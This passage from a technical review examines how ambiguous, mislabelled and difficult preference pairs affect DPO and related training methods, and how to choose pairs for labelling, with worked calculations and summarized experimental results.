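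A more selective correction did not help much either. As a baseline for Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues used ArmoRM to find and flip mislabelled pairs in UltraFeedback. This raised the length-controlled win rate of ordinary DPO by only 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. I think this is stronger evidence against gross labelling errors than the result of flipping whole blocks, because it targets individual labels. But on a near-tie, ArmoRM may only replace one arbitrary label with another, whereas discarding the pair removes the noise.

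Gao and colleagues tested two other explanations. A sorted run switches from one kind of pair to another, which could make the model forget what it had learned, so they mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch. They also tried higher and lower learning rates. The win rate still fell in both tests.

### Larger models can use more of the ranking

The best evidence that difficulty itself matters comes from varying model size. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on the Argilla pairs, sorted from easy to difficult, and fitted a parabola to win rate against the share of pairs used. The curve peaked at 64% of the pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model.

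A larger model may well be able to learn from the pairs between the 64% and 81% marks if they are correctly labelled but require arithmetic or Filipino. If their labels were random, it should benefit no more than a smaller model would. A model that cannot multiply can't detect the rule that makes "408" preferable to "418". It can still lower its loss on that pair by learning something irrelevant, such as favouring answers that contain zeros, which would explain why such pairs do harm instead of having no effect.

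The shift may also have another explanation, because each model ranked the pairs by its own validation loss. A strong model has a low loss on correctly labelled arithmetic, so its highest-loss pairs are mostly mislabelled. A weak model has a high loss on both kinds of pair and mixes them together in its ranking. The best cut-off would then come later for the strong model partly because its ranking separates the two kinds better. Training the smallest model on the largest model's ranking would help show how much of the shift comes from the ranking. Gao and colleagues tried something like the reverse, giving a 7-billion-parameter model the ranking of a 3-billion-parameter one, and it did slightly worse than with its own.

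Model size matters on either reading, though the evidence covers only one model family and one dataset, with ArmoRM as the judge. Even the largest model did best without the last 19% of the pairs, where the doubtful labels seem to be.

### Selecting pairs with a perfect reward model

Wibisono and colleagues measure a pair's difficulty by the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. They assume access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores are correct by definition, so the measured gap is the true gap. They found that easier pairs, those with larger gaps, consistently gave better results than harder ones, especially for smaller base models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth as much training. Easier pairs kept their advantage when the reward estimates were noisy.

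The result held for reward models, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and every answer receives a reward. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. For example, if correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and two out of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

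GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the size of the gap between them. In a group of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 0.51 and 0.49. GRPO can therefore give a trivial difference as much weight as an important one, much as DPO does at the start of training.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports the same pattern for ordinary DPO without a perfect reward model. It compares training runs on random samples of 5,000 pairs from groups with different score gaps. Wider gaps gave higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2, both raw and length-controlled, and the training loss fell faster. The samples were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference.

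Whether the oracle result conflicts with the information argument depends on how the labels are generated from the oracle's scores. If they are coin labels, drawn with Bradley-Terry probabilities, there is no real conflict. In the earlier example where the margin grows with the number of worked examples, the most informative margin was 2.4, and every margin between 0.5 and about 6.6 carries more information than a margin of 0.5. Clear pairs should therefore be more useful than near-ties unless their gaps are very large.

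If the oracle always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen, every label is right, and the conflict looks sharper. With correct labels, binary search needed only ten near-ties to match thousands of random pairs. But that search was for one unknown number, and each question depended on the earlier answers, whereas a language model has to learn many things from a fixed set of pairs.

A perfect reward model also doesn't remove the confound Pan and colleagues studied between the gap and the quality of the chosen response. Easy pairs might work better partly because their chosen responses are better, which would also fit the finding that they help smaller models more.

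### Why scarce data favour clear pairs

Research on pruning (discarding part of a training set) offers a reason clear pairs can be more useful even when every label is correct. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) analyses a perceptron, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and predicts a label from the sign of the total. A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights labels every example, and an example's margin is its distance from the teacher's boundary. In this setting, keeping the hard examples, which lie close to the boundary, works best when data are abundant, but keeping the easy ones works better when data are scarce.

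A preference pair fits this description if reward is a weighted sum of features. The example is the difference between the two responses' features, the label is the sign of the difference in their rewards, and a pair with nearly equal rewards lies close to the decision boundary.

A rough calculation shows why scarcity matters. Take d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and n correctly labelled pairs. The simplest way to estimate the weights is to average the feature differences, chosen minus rejected. Each pair adds its true margin in the right direction and random variation in all the others. If the average margin is m, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights is about

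m / √(m² + d/n)

The angle divided by 180° gives the share of new pairs that the estimate ranks wrongly. With 1,000 features:

| Labelled pairs | Errors after training on clear pairs (m = 1.5) | Errors after training on near-ties (m = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 15% |

Near-ties do badly because very little of the difference between their responses lies in the direction that matters. They rule out weights that are only slightly wrong, but averaging doesn't use this information. A learner that searches for weights consistent with every label can use it, but only once it has enough pairs to find roughly the right direction.

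DPO starts out much closer to averaging, because its weights are equal at first and change little while the implicit margins stay small. A single pass through the data with a small β may therefore end before the advantage of near-ties appears. Nobody has tested whether this explains the oracle result, but training for longer on much larger sets of hard pairs would be an easy way to check.

### When the source of the labels is imperfect

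Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, add imperfect labels to the theory. Their model has three sets of weights: the true ones, those of the "generator" that labels the training data, and those of the "pruner" that estimates how hard each example is. The generator's quality is ρ, the cosine of the angle between its weights and the true ones.

One proof covers the case where examples vastly outnumber features and the developer keeps a fixed share of the examples. It shows that, with an excellent pruner, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error if the generator is excellent, but keeping the easiest does if the generator is poor.

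The reason lies in where a poor generator makes its mistakes. Its boundary is tilted relative to the true one, and it mislabels the examples that fall between the two. When ρ = 0.9 it mislabels 14% of examples overall, and the rate depends heavily on the true margin:

| True margin, in standard deviations | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | Almost none |

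Errors of this kind concentrate near ties even when everyone is careful. They are also systematic, like a rater's bias towards length, so more data will not average them out.

In simulations, Dohmatob and colleagues compared keeping the hardest examples with keeping a random selection, for subsets of different sizes. Training on all the data was best when data were scarce or the generator was poor. Keeping only a small set of hard examples was best in one case, when data were abundant and the generator was strong.

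They found a similar switch on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. A model labelled the images and judged their difficulty. Keeping the easy examples worked better when this model had trained on 160,000 images, but keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on all 1.2 million. We can't tell from this experiment whether volume or label quality caused the switch, because a larger training set also made the labelling model more accurate.

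These results favor near-ties only when a developer has many preference pairs and very reliable labels. Few developers have both, because raters often disagree. The theory does not explain why larger models can use harder pairs, because it assumes the same form of classifier throughout and includes nothing that corresponds to model size.

### Difficult prompts

The difficulty of a prompt is separate from the margin between two answers to it. Multiplying 17 by 24 is difficult for a small model, but the correct answer, "408", is much better than "418". Two answers to an easy question about boiling an egg can be equally good.

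In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward-model score of ten answers from the model to be trained. They took the lowest-scoring quarter of UltraFeedback prompts, paired the best and worst of five answers to each, and trained with DPO. For comparison, they trained on equal numbers of the other prompts and averaged the results over three random samples. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

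| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter of prompts | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Difficult prompts still improved every model, but they helped the first two less than easier prompts did. Tulu's raw win rate was 18.8% after training on the difficult prompts and 32.1% after training on the easier ones, though length exaggerates the difference, since the easier prompts also made its answers 40% longer. The gap nearly disappeared for the Llama model, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to greater capacity. The Llama and Tulu models are the same size, so capacity here has to mean what a model has already learned.

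Taking the chosen responses for difficult prompts from 20 samples instead of five, or from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, did not improve the final win rate. Training from easy to difficult prompts did not improve it either, but dropping the hardest quarter of prompts gave a slight gain.

An average reward is an unreliable measure of difficulty because the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix how scores compare across prompts. Some "difficult" prompts may just be ones that the reward model scores low. However, Xiao and colleagues found that a second reward model, trained on different data with a different loss, ranked the prompts similarly.

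In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so wrong labels are much less of a worry. Even so, results from training with GRPO on such problems differ on which difficulty works best. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that the hardest problems gave the largest gains, up to 47%, and the easiest gave the smallest. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), medium-difficulty problems worked best for all three models, but beat the full data by less than a point. Training on hard problems alone lowered average scores by 1 to 11 points.

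Both may be right because of how the advantage is defined. If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With eight answers per group, a model that solves a problem half the time gets a mixed group 99% of the time. At a success rate of 10%, this falls to 57%, and at 1%, to 8%. Hard problems are therefore useful as long as the model sometimes solves them. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) likewise attributes the small gains from very hard questions to the rarity of correct answers.

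Here too, which problems are too hard depends on the model. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model improved steadily on MATH, a set of competition problems, while a half-billion-parameter model made no consistent progress. Both models improved on the easier problems in GSM8K.

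## How the training loss changes what a hard pair does

A pair that harms a model under DPO may help the same model under a different loss. The label records only which response is better, so the loss determines how far apart the model has to move the two responses' probabilities and whether it can do this by making both responses less likely.

### Unlimited and finite targets

The two equivalent egg timings have a true margin of about zero, so the label could have gone either way, and a well-trained model's implicit margin m should also be near zero. But every DPO update on the pair widens the margin, and there is usually no opposite label to narrow it. If each update increased the margin by exactly its gradient weight, σ(−m), the margin would pass 1 after three updates, 3 after about 20 and 5 after about 150. With β = 0.1, a margin of 3 means that the chosen timing has become about ten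 trillion times more likely relative to the rejected one.

Label smoothing gives the loss a finite target by mixing in the loss for the opposite label:

smoothed loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

If ε is the assumed chance that the label is wrong, the push on the margin m becomes (1 − ε) − σ(m), which is zero when m = log[(1 − ε)/ε]. With ε = 0.4, the target margin is about 0.41.

| Implicit margin | Push under DPO | Push under the smoothed loss, ε = 0.4 |
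|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.35 |

The loss corrected for a known rate of flipped labels looks similar, but it subtracts the reversed-label loss instead of adding it, so a single pair still has no finite target.

A target of 0.41 suits the egg timings but is far too low for "408" against "418". Smoothing every pair by the same amount therefore corrects the error on the first pair but introduces one on the second. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a DPO variant that penalises the squared distance from a fixed target, has the same drawback.

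In a single pass through the data, DPO may never push the two responses in a near-tie far apart. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports a test of DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose two responses had identical ratings. Training on these ties lowered a Llama 3 8B model's length-controlled win rate from 3.7% to 2.7% when both responses were good and to 2.9% when both were poor. It raised a Mistral 7B model's win rate from 2.4% to 4.2% and 3.3%, respectively. Most of these changes are close to the noise, so a small number of exact ties seems to have little effect, good or bad.

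### Dynamic target margins

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, keep ambiguous pairs but demand less of them. They start from a loss that subtracts a target γ from the margin:

loss = −log σ(m − γ)

SimPO uses the same target margin, γ, for every pair. Sun and colleagues recalculate γ for each pair during training, choosing values that lower the loss while a penalty keeps them close to equal. Pairs the model already separates widely end up with higher targets than pairs with small margins.

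Training still pushes a pair's margin m upward after it passes the target γ, because the pair's weight, σ(γ − m), stays positive. Suppose the usual target is 1. Lowering it to 0.5 for an ambiguous pair with a margin of 0.2 reduces that pair's weight from 0.69 to 0.57. Raising it to 1.5 for a clear pair with a margin of 3 increases that pair's weight from 0.12 to 0.18. The ambiguous pair still gets about three times the weight of the clear one.

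The method also relies on the model's own margin, so it demands less on the arithmetic pair from a model that cannot multiply.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on four instruction-tuned models, pairing the best of five responses with the worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors of about 1.2 to 1.5 points.

| Model | DPO | DPO, fixed smoothing | DPO, dynamic targets | SimPO | SimPO, dynamic targets |
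|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.8% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 54.3% | 55.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.8% | 68.2% | 70.6% | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.3% | 34.1% | 34.4% | 33.3% | 39.0% |

Dynamic targets helped in every case and raised SimPO's Arena-Hard scores by 2 to 7 points. With DPO, though, smoothing all labels equally worked about as well on three of the four models. After the researchers flipped 20% of Mistral's labels at random, SimPO scored 24.5% on its own, 25.8% with fixed smoothing, and 25.9% with dynamic targets. Random flips are a poor test of the main idea because they affect clear pairs as often as near-ties.

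Small gains from new losses call for some caution. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat ordinary DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses, so a model can lower it while making the chosen response less likely. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected response's falls by 20, the margin still grows by 1.5 when β = 0.1. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". The lost probability must go to other responses, and the fall is harmless only if those are as good as the chosen one.

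This effect appeared in experiments with a single prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and sharply raised that of "Yes". Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and made "No" and "Never" more likely.

The cause lies in how a language model scores the next token. It multiplies a vector that represents the text so far by a vector for each token. An update on a pair of one-token answers moves the text vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors have two components and the first stands for negation. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). The direction is then (−1, −1), which points away from negation because "Never" is the more negative word. A step half that long has these effects:

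| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 85% | 53% |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 5% | 1% |
| Yes | +1 | 10% | 46% |

"No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen. But "No" has become less likely overall, and most of the probability it lost has gone to "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of those vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, then

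similarity score = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict the fall. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, so the score partly reflects length.

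Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt and used DPO to train Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. Training reduced Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely, prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusal rates further.

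### Similar responses are not always near-ties

The model represents two refusals similarly, and they are also nearly tied in safety, so the refusal experiment cannot show which property caused the harm. Displacement does not require a small margin. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, even though the two answers are opposites. Most of the notable gains in probability went to other spellings of "yes", so this displacement was harmless.

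A rejected response that the model would almost never write can also cause displacement, even when the quality gap is wide. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already unlikely response moves probability towards whatever the model was most likely to write. Its remedy is to fine-tune the model on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one is less unlikely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points to another possible cause. Updating on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response, but also of responses with similar meanings. Over a large dataset, these side effects can work against one another.

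D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested pairs that are similar in wording but differ in quality. They took answers from Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4 Turbo improve each one with as few changes as possible. Each revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. One revision corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three. For comparison, they paired Llama's answers with ones GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch, and with other answers from Llama.

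They trained Llama on each dataset with DPO and with a loss called APO-zero:

APO-zero loss = −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻)

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. They enter the loss separately, so minimizing it requires making the chosen response more likely than it was before training, and lowering both rewards is not enough. The weight on each response, σ(r)σ(−r), shrinks as its reward r moves away from zero in either direction.

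The table shows the largest gain across 18 checkpoints on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored about 41% before training.

| Chosen response | Word overlap with rejected response | DPO, June version | APO-zero, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision by GPT-4 Turbo | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
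| Better of two Llama answers | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| New answer by GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

The minimal revisions share the most words with the rejected responses, yet they gave the best result on both versions. Entirely new answers from the same stronger model made Llama worse under both losses. A filter that discards pairs with similar wording would have removed the most useful data here.

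How much the loss matters is less certain. On the June questions, APO-zero beat DPO by 7 points on the revised pairs, but on the August questions its lead was less than 1 point. Taking the best of 18 checkpoints also inflates every gain.

The best loss may also depend on whether the chosen responses are better than what the model already writes. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also designed APO-down, a loss that lowers the probability of both responses but lowers that of the rejected one more. It worked best on a fourth dataset, where models weaker than Llama had written about 80% of the chosen responses. Raising the probability of such responses would make the model's answers worse, so some displacement can be useful.

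### Other ways to prevent displacement

Some researchers change the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that this penalty must meet a certain condition to prevent displacement. A new loss that meets the condition reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. The proof doesn't show that meeting the condition is enough to prevent displacement, and it concerns the optimal model rather than how the model changes during training.

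Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, instead use pairs of similar responses without computing a gradient from them. They set aside pairs whose two responses differ by at most 3 in log-probability under the reference model. They train on the rest with DPO, then make many small random changes to the model's output layer and test each on a batch of the pairs they set aside. A change counts as a success if it makes the chosen responses more likely on average and the rejected ones less likely. They then update the model in a direction based on which changes succeeded.

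Training the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with DPO on all pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 32.6%, and leaving out the similar pairs gave 32.9%. Adding those pairs back through the random search raised it to 35.8%. The search added 1 to 3 points for all four models tested, but lowered one Mistral model's Arena-Hard score from 14.2% to 10.5%. The main comparison doesn't include a run that applies the same search to the other pairs, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

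### Fine-tuning on the chosen response

A simpler option is to ignore the rejected response. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* proposes MixDPO, which uses the gap between the responses' existing ratings to decide how to train on each pair:

1. Sort the pairs from the widest rating gap to the narrowest.
2. Train with DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5.
3. Fine-tune on the chosen responses of the remaining pairs, minimising the average negative log-probability per token.

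On UltraFeedback, the last step covers 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the data. It does not train the model to make rejected responses less likely, so it cannot cause displacement the way DPO does. It also makes labelling errors on true near-ties harmless. If a rater picks the wrong one of two answers about egg timing, the model still learns to write an equally good answer. A wrong label on a clear-gap pair would still teach the model a bad answer.

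The win rates below use GPT-4.1 as the judge. LC is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, LC | Llama 3 8B, raw win rate | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, LC | Mistral 7B, raw win rate | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
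| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 3.9% | 5.5% | 10.2% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% |

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* describes MixDPO's improvement as consistent across benchmarks, but Llama scored nearly 4 points lower on Arena-Hard with MixDPO than with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, MixDPO had the best length-controlled win rate for both models.

The benefit depends on fine-tuning on only a few pairs. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered Llama's length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%. At 1.5, where half the pairs went to fine-tuning, it was 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference training. Fine-tuning on every chosen response in UltraFeedback gave 0.3%. Since the chosen responses are poor fine-tuning data in bulk, the small final stage is less likely to work by teaching better content. It may instead counteract DPO's tendency to encourage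 long answers. Consistent with this, the final stage raised the length-controlled win rate and slightly lowered the raw one, compared with discarding the hard pairs.

A test of robustness to rating errors gives better evidence that the hardest pairs belong in the fine-tuning stage. The researchers swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth, so DPO trained on the hardest pairs and fine-tuning used slightly easier ones. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the data is therefore not enough by itself. However, the swap changed the data for both stages, so either change could have caused the drop.

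The paper attributes the harm from hard pairs to displacement, but its comparisons give this little support. Three losses designed to prevent displacement scored between 4.3% and 4.6%, about half of DPO's score. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest similarity scores gave 8.1%, slightly below DPO. Poor tuning could explain some of these results, but if displacement were the main problem, at least one of the remedies should have helped.

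### Easy pairs first

MixDPO's sorting step comes from curriculum learning, which orders training examples from easy to hard. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) applied it to image generation. A reward model ranks several images for each prompt, and training starts with pairs far apart in the ranking, on the theory that the model should learn obvious differences before subtle ones. The method leaves out pairs closer than a minimum gap. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO learns poorly from pairs with small reward-model margins, which make up almost half of Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, and also used a reward model to keep them out of DPO training.

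According to *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the ambiguity of a pair is one of two sources of noise in the DPO gradient, so a curriculum that sorts by ambiguity alone leaves the other uncontrolled.

Sorting pairs from easy to hard can also act as mild filtering. MixDPO uses a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate to almost zero by the end of training. If a single cosine schedule spans the whole sorted run, the harder half of the pairs receives 18% of the total step size, and the hardest tenth receives about 0.2%. Any gain over random order may come from giving hard pairs less influence rather than from learning easy ones first. That would fit Selective DPO's finding that leaving out difficult pairs mattered more than the order of the rest.

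### How β changes the best data

In DPO, β determines how far the probabilities must move before a pair stops contributing much to training. Let u be the log-ratio difference, which is the implicit margin divided by β. The gradient of the loss with respect to u has magnitude βσ(−βu). The table shows how much of this initial magnitude remains as u grows.

| Log-ratio difference u | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
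|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 71% | 9% |
| 30 | 85% | 9% | Almost none |
| 300 | 9% | Almost none | Almost none |

With β = 0.01, even a near-tie keeps changing the model until its probabilities have shifted enormously. Deng and colleagues found that DPO with this value made two instruction-tuned models produce broken text. MixDPO's experiments also used β = 0.01, so hard pairs may do less damage under DPO with a more typical β.

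In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how β interacts with the gap. Their "low gap" data were the original pairs from Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset. For the "high gap" data, they kept the chosen responses and replaced the rejected ones with text from a small Pythia model. On the low-gap data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap data, raising β improved the results. A developer who compared the two datasets at a single β could therefore get a different answer from one who tuned β for each.

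However, the cause may be the source of the rejected responses rather than the gap. The new ones came from a model similar to the one being trained, while the original ones came from other models. With a small β, DPO on the new pairs would push the model far from its own typical writing, whatever the gap in quality.

Based on these results, Wu and colleagues adjust β for each batch:

β for the batch = β₀ × [1 + α × (average margin in the batch − running average margin)]

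Here β₀ is the usual value and α controls the size of the adjustment. The full method also uses a filter that favours pairs near the running average margin and keeps 80% of each batch. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 51.5% with DPO, 53.4% with the filter alone, 55.2% with the adjustment alone and 57.1% with both. For the smallest model, the filter helped more than the adjustment did. In later tests by Sun and colleagues, the full method improved DPO's length-controlled win rate by only 0.1 to 1.4 points.

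Wu and colleagues lower β for small-margin pairs to allow larger updates, whereas dynamic targets are meant to reduce the influence of those pairs. Early in training, however, both methods reduce it. The push on u starts at β/2, so halving β also halves the push. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 strengthens the push only once u exceeds about 18.

On a mixture with 40% high-gap data, adjusting β separately for every pair lowered the win rate from 29.2% with ordinary DPO to 16.8%, while adjusting β by batch raised it to 34.9%. Some individual pairs have extreme margins, which can make β extreme too, but batch averages vary much less.

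Wu and colleagues also compared three filters that each removed a fifth of every batch. Removing the pairs with the largest gradients worked better than removing those with the smallest gradients or some of each. DPO gives the most weight to pairs with negative margins, so filtering out the largest gradients removes these pairs before near-ties. Adjusting β improved results with all three filters, so it did not make filtering unnecessary.

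## Choosing which pairs to have labelled

A developer who buys labels has to choose the pairs before anyone has judged them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a large preference dataset was built, gives a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 and a time of ten seconds to five minutes per human label. A team of fewer than 20 annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for the project.

The developer chooses pairs before they are labelled, so it cannot reject a pair because its label looks suspicious. A pair with a predicted gap of 5 may turn out to be clear, or its label may contradict the prediction, and the developer pays for the label either way.

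### Two reasons for a small predicted margin

A reward model that cannot multiply predicts a margin of zero between "408" and "418" as answers to 17 × 24, just as it does between the two egg timings. Only a label on the arithmetic pair would teach it much, because only that pair has a wide true margin. A rule that selects pairs with the smallest predicted margins gives both pairs the same priority.

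Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however much data one collects, while epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that the Bradley-Terry model gives each response a fixed reward, so all the aleatoric uncertainty lies in the rater's choice and any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. The margin from a single model cannot separate the two, because a margin of zero gives a prediction of 50% whether the rewards are equal or the model has had too little data to estimate them well.

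### What disagreement between models adds

Several reward models trained on the same labels can help choose which pairs to have labelled, provided they start from different random weights or are trained on different samples of the data. The models should agree where the labels determine the answer, but may differ elsewhere. For example, all of them might score the egg timings as tied, while half score "408" higher and the other half score "418" higher.

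Mutual information turns this into a score. It measures how much one label is expected to reduce the uncertainty about which model is right:

mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

H is the label entropy. The first term measures the total uncertainty about the label, and the second measures the part that would remain if we knew which model was right. The table shows this calculation for four models, with entropies in bits.

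| Pair | Margins under the four models | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equivalent egg timings | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "408" and "418" | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

If a rater picks "408", the probability that the models favouring "408" are right rises from 50% to 95%. A label on the egg timings does not change the probability that any model is right.

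The most informative pairs need not have an average prediction near 50%. If two of the four models predict a margin of 3 and the other two predict 0, the average prediction is 73% and the mutual information is 0.21 bits, more than for the egg timings.

The score also depends on how well the models estimate label noise. If raters flipped 30% of the labels on the arithmetic pair, a label would provide only 0.10 bits of information instead of 0.72. If all four models wrongly favoured "418", they would agree, so the rule would skip a pair that could correct them.

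### Buying the smallest or the largest implicit margins

Some methods avoid training several models and instead rank pairs by the language model's own implicit margin. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested pairs from both ends of this ranking in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. They first trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples. The model then wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt.

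Two methods ranked pairs by margin. The first picked the pair with the smallest or largest margin from the 28 pairs for each prompt. The second took one random pair for each prompt, then kept those with the smallest or largest margins across the whole set. The reward model PairRM supplied the labels in place of human raters.

With both methods, the pairs with the smallest margins gave higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2 than random pairs, and those with the largest margins gave lower ones. In the ranking across prompts, adding the 5,000 pairs with the smallest margins to the other 15,000 raised the win rate, while adding the 5,000 with the largest margins to the other 15,000 lowered it. The model's ranking agreed with PairRM's label on 54% to 55% of the small-margin pairs and 61% to 63% of the large-margin ones, so small margins marked pairs that the model could barely rank.

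This is better evidence for near-ties than Qi and colleagues' result, because ranking by absolute margin does not put contradicted pairs first. But PairRM's labels follow one fixed scoring rule, even on pairs that people would judge almost at random. Yang and colleagues also counted every label as equally expensive, although they acknowledge that some pairs are harder to judge.

The comparison was repeated over three rounds, with 5,000 new labels and new responses in each. Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins improved the model in every round, while random selection stopped helping and then made the model worse. Collecting more of the labels in early rounds gave a win rate of 13.5% as judged by GPT-4, compared with 13.1% for equal rounds and 12.1% for collecting more in later ones. These differences are close to the noise.

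*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) recommends labelling pairs from the opposite end of the ranking, those with the largest absolute implicit margins. The aim is to find pairs that the model ranks confidently but wrongly, since DPO gives those pairs the most weight. Because these pairs can't be identified in advance, the method also labels many that the model already ranks correctly.

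The value of labelling large-margin pairs depends on how overconfident the model is. At a margin of 3, the model's predicted chance of being right is 95%. If it is right that often, the labels don't move the margin on average. If it is right only 60% of the time, the average movement is 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35, a strong correction. A pair with a margin of zero and the same 60% preference would move by only 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 on average.

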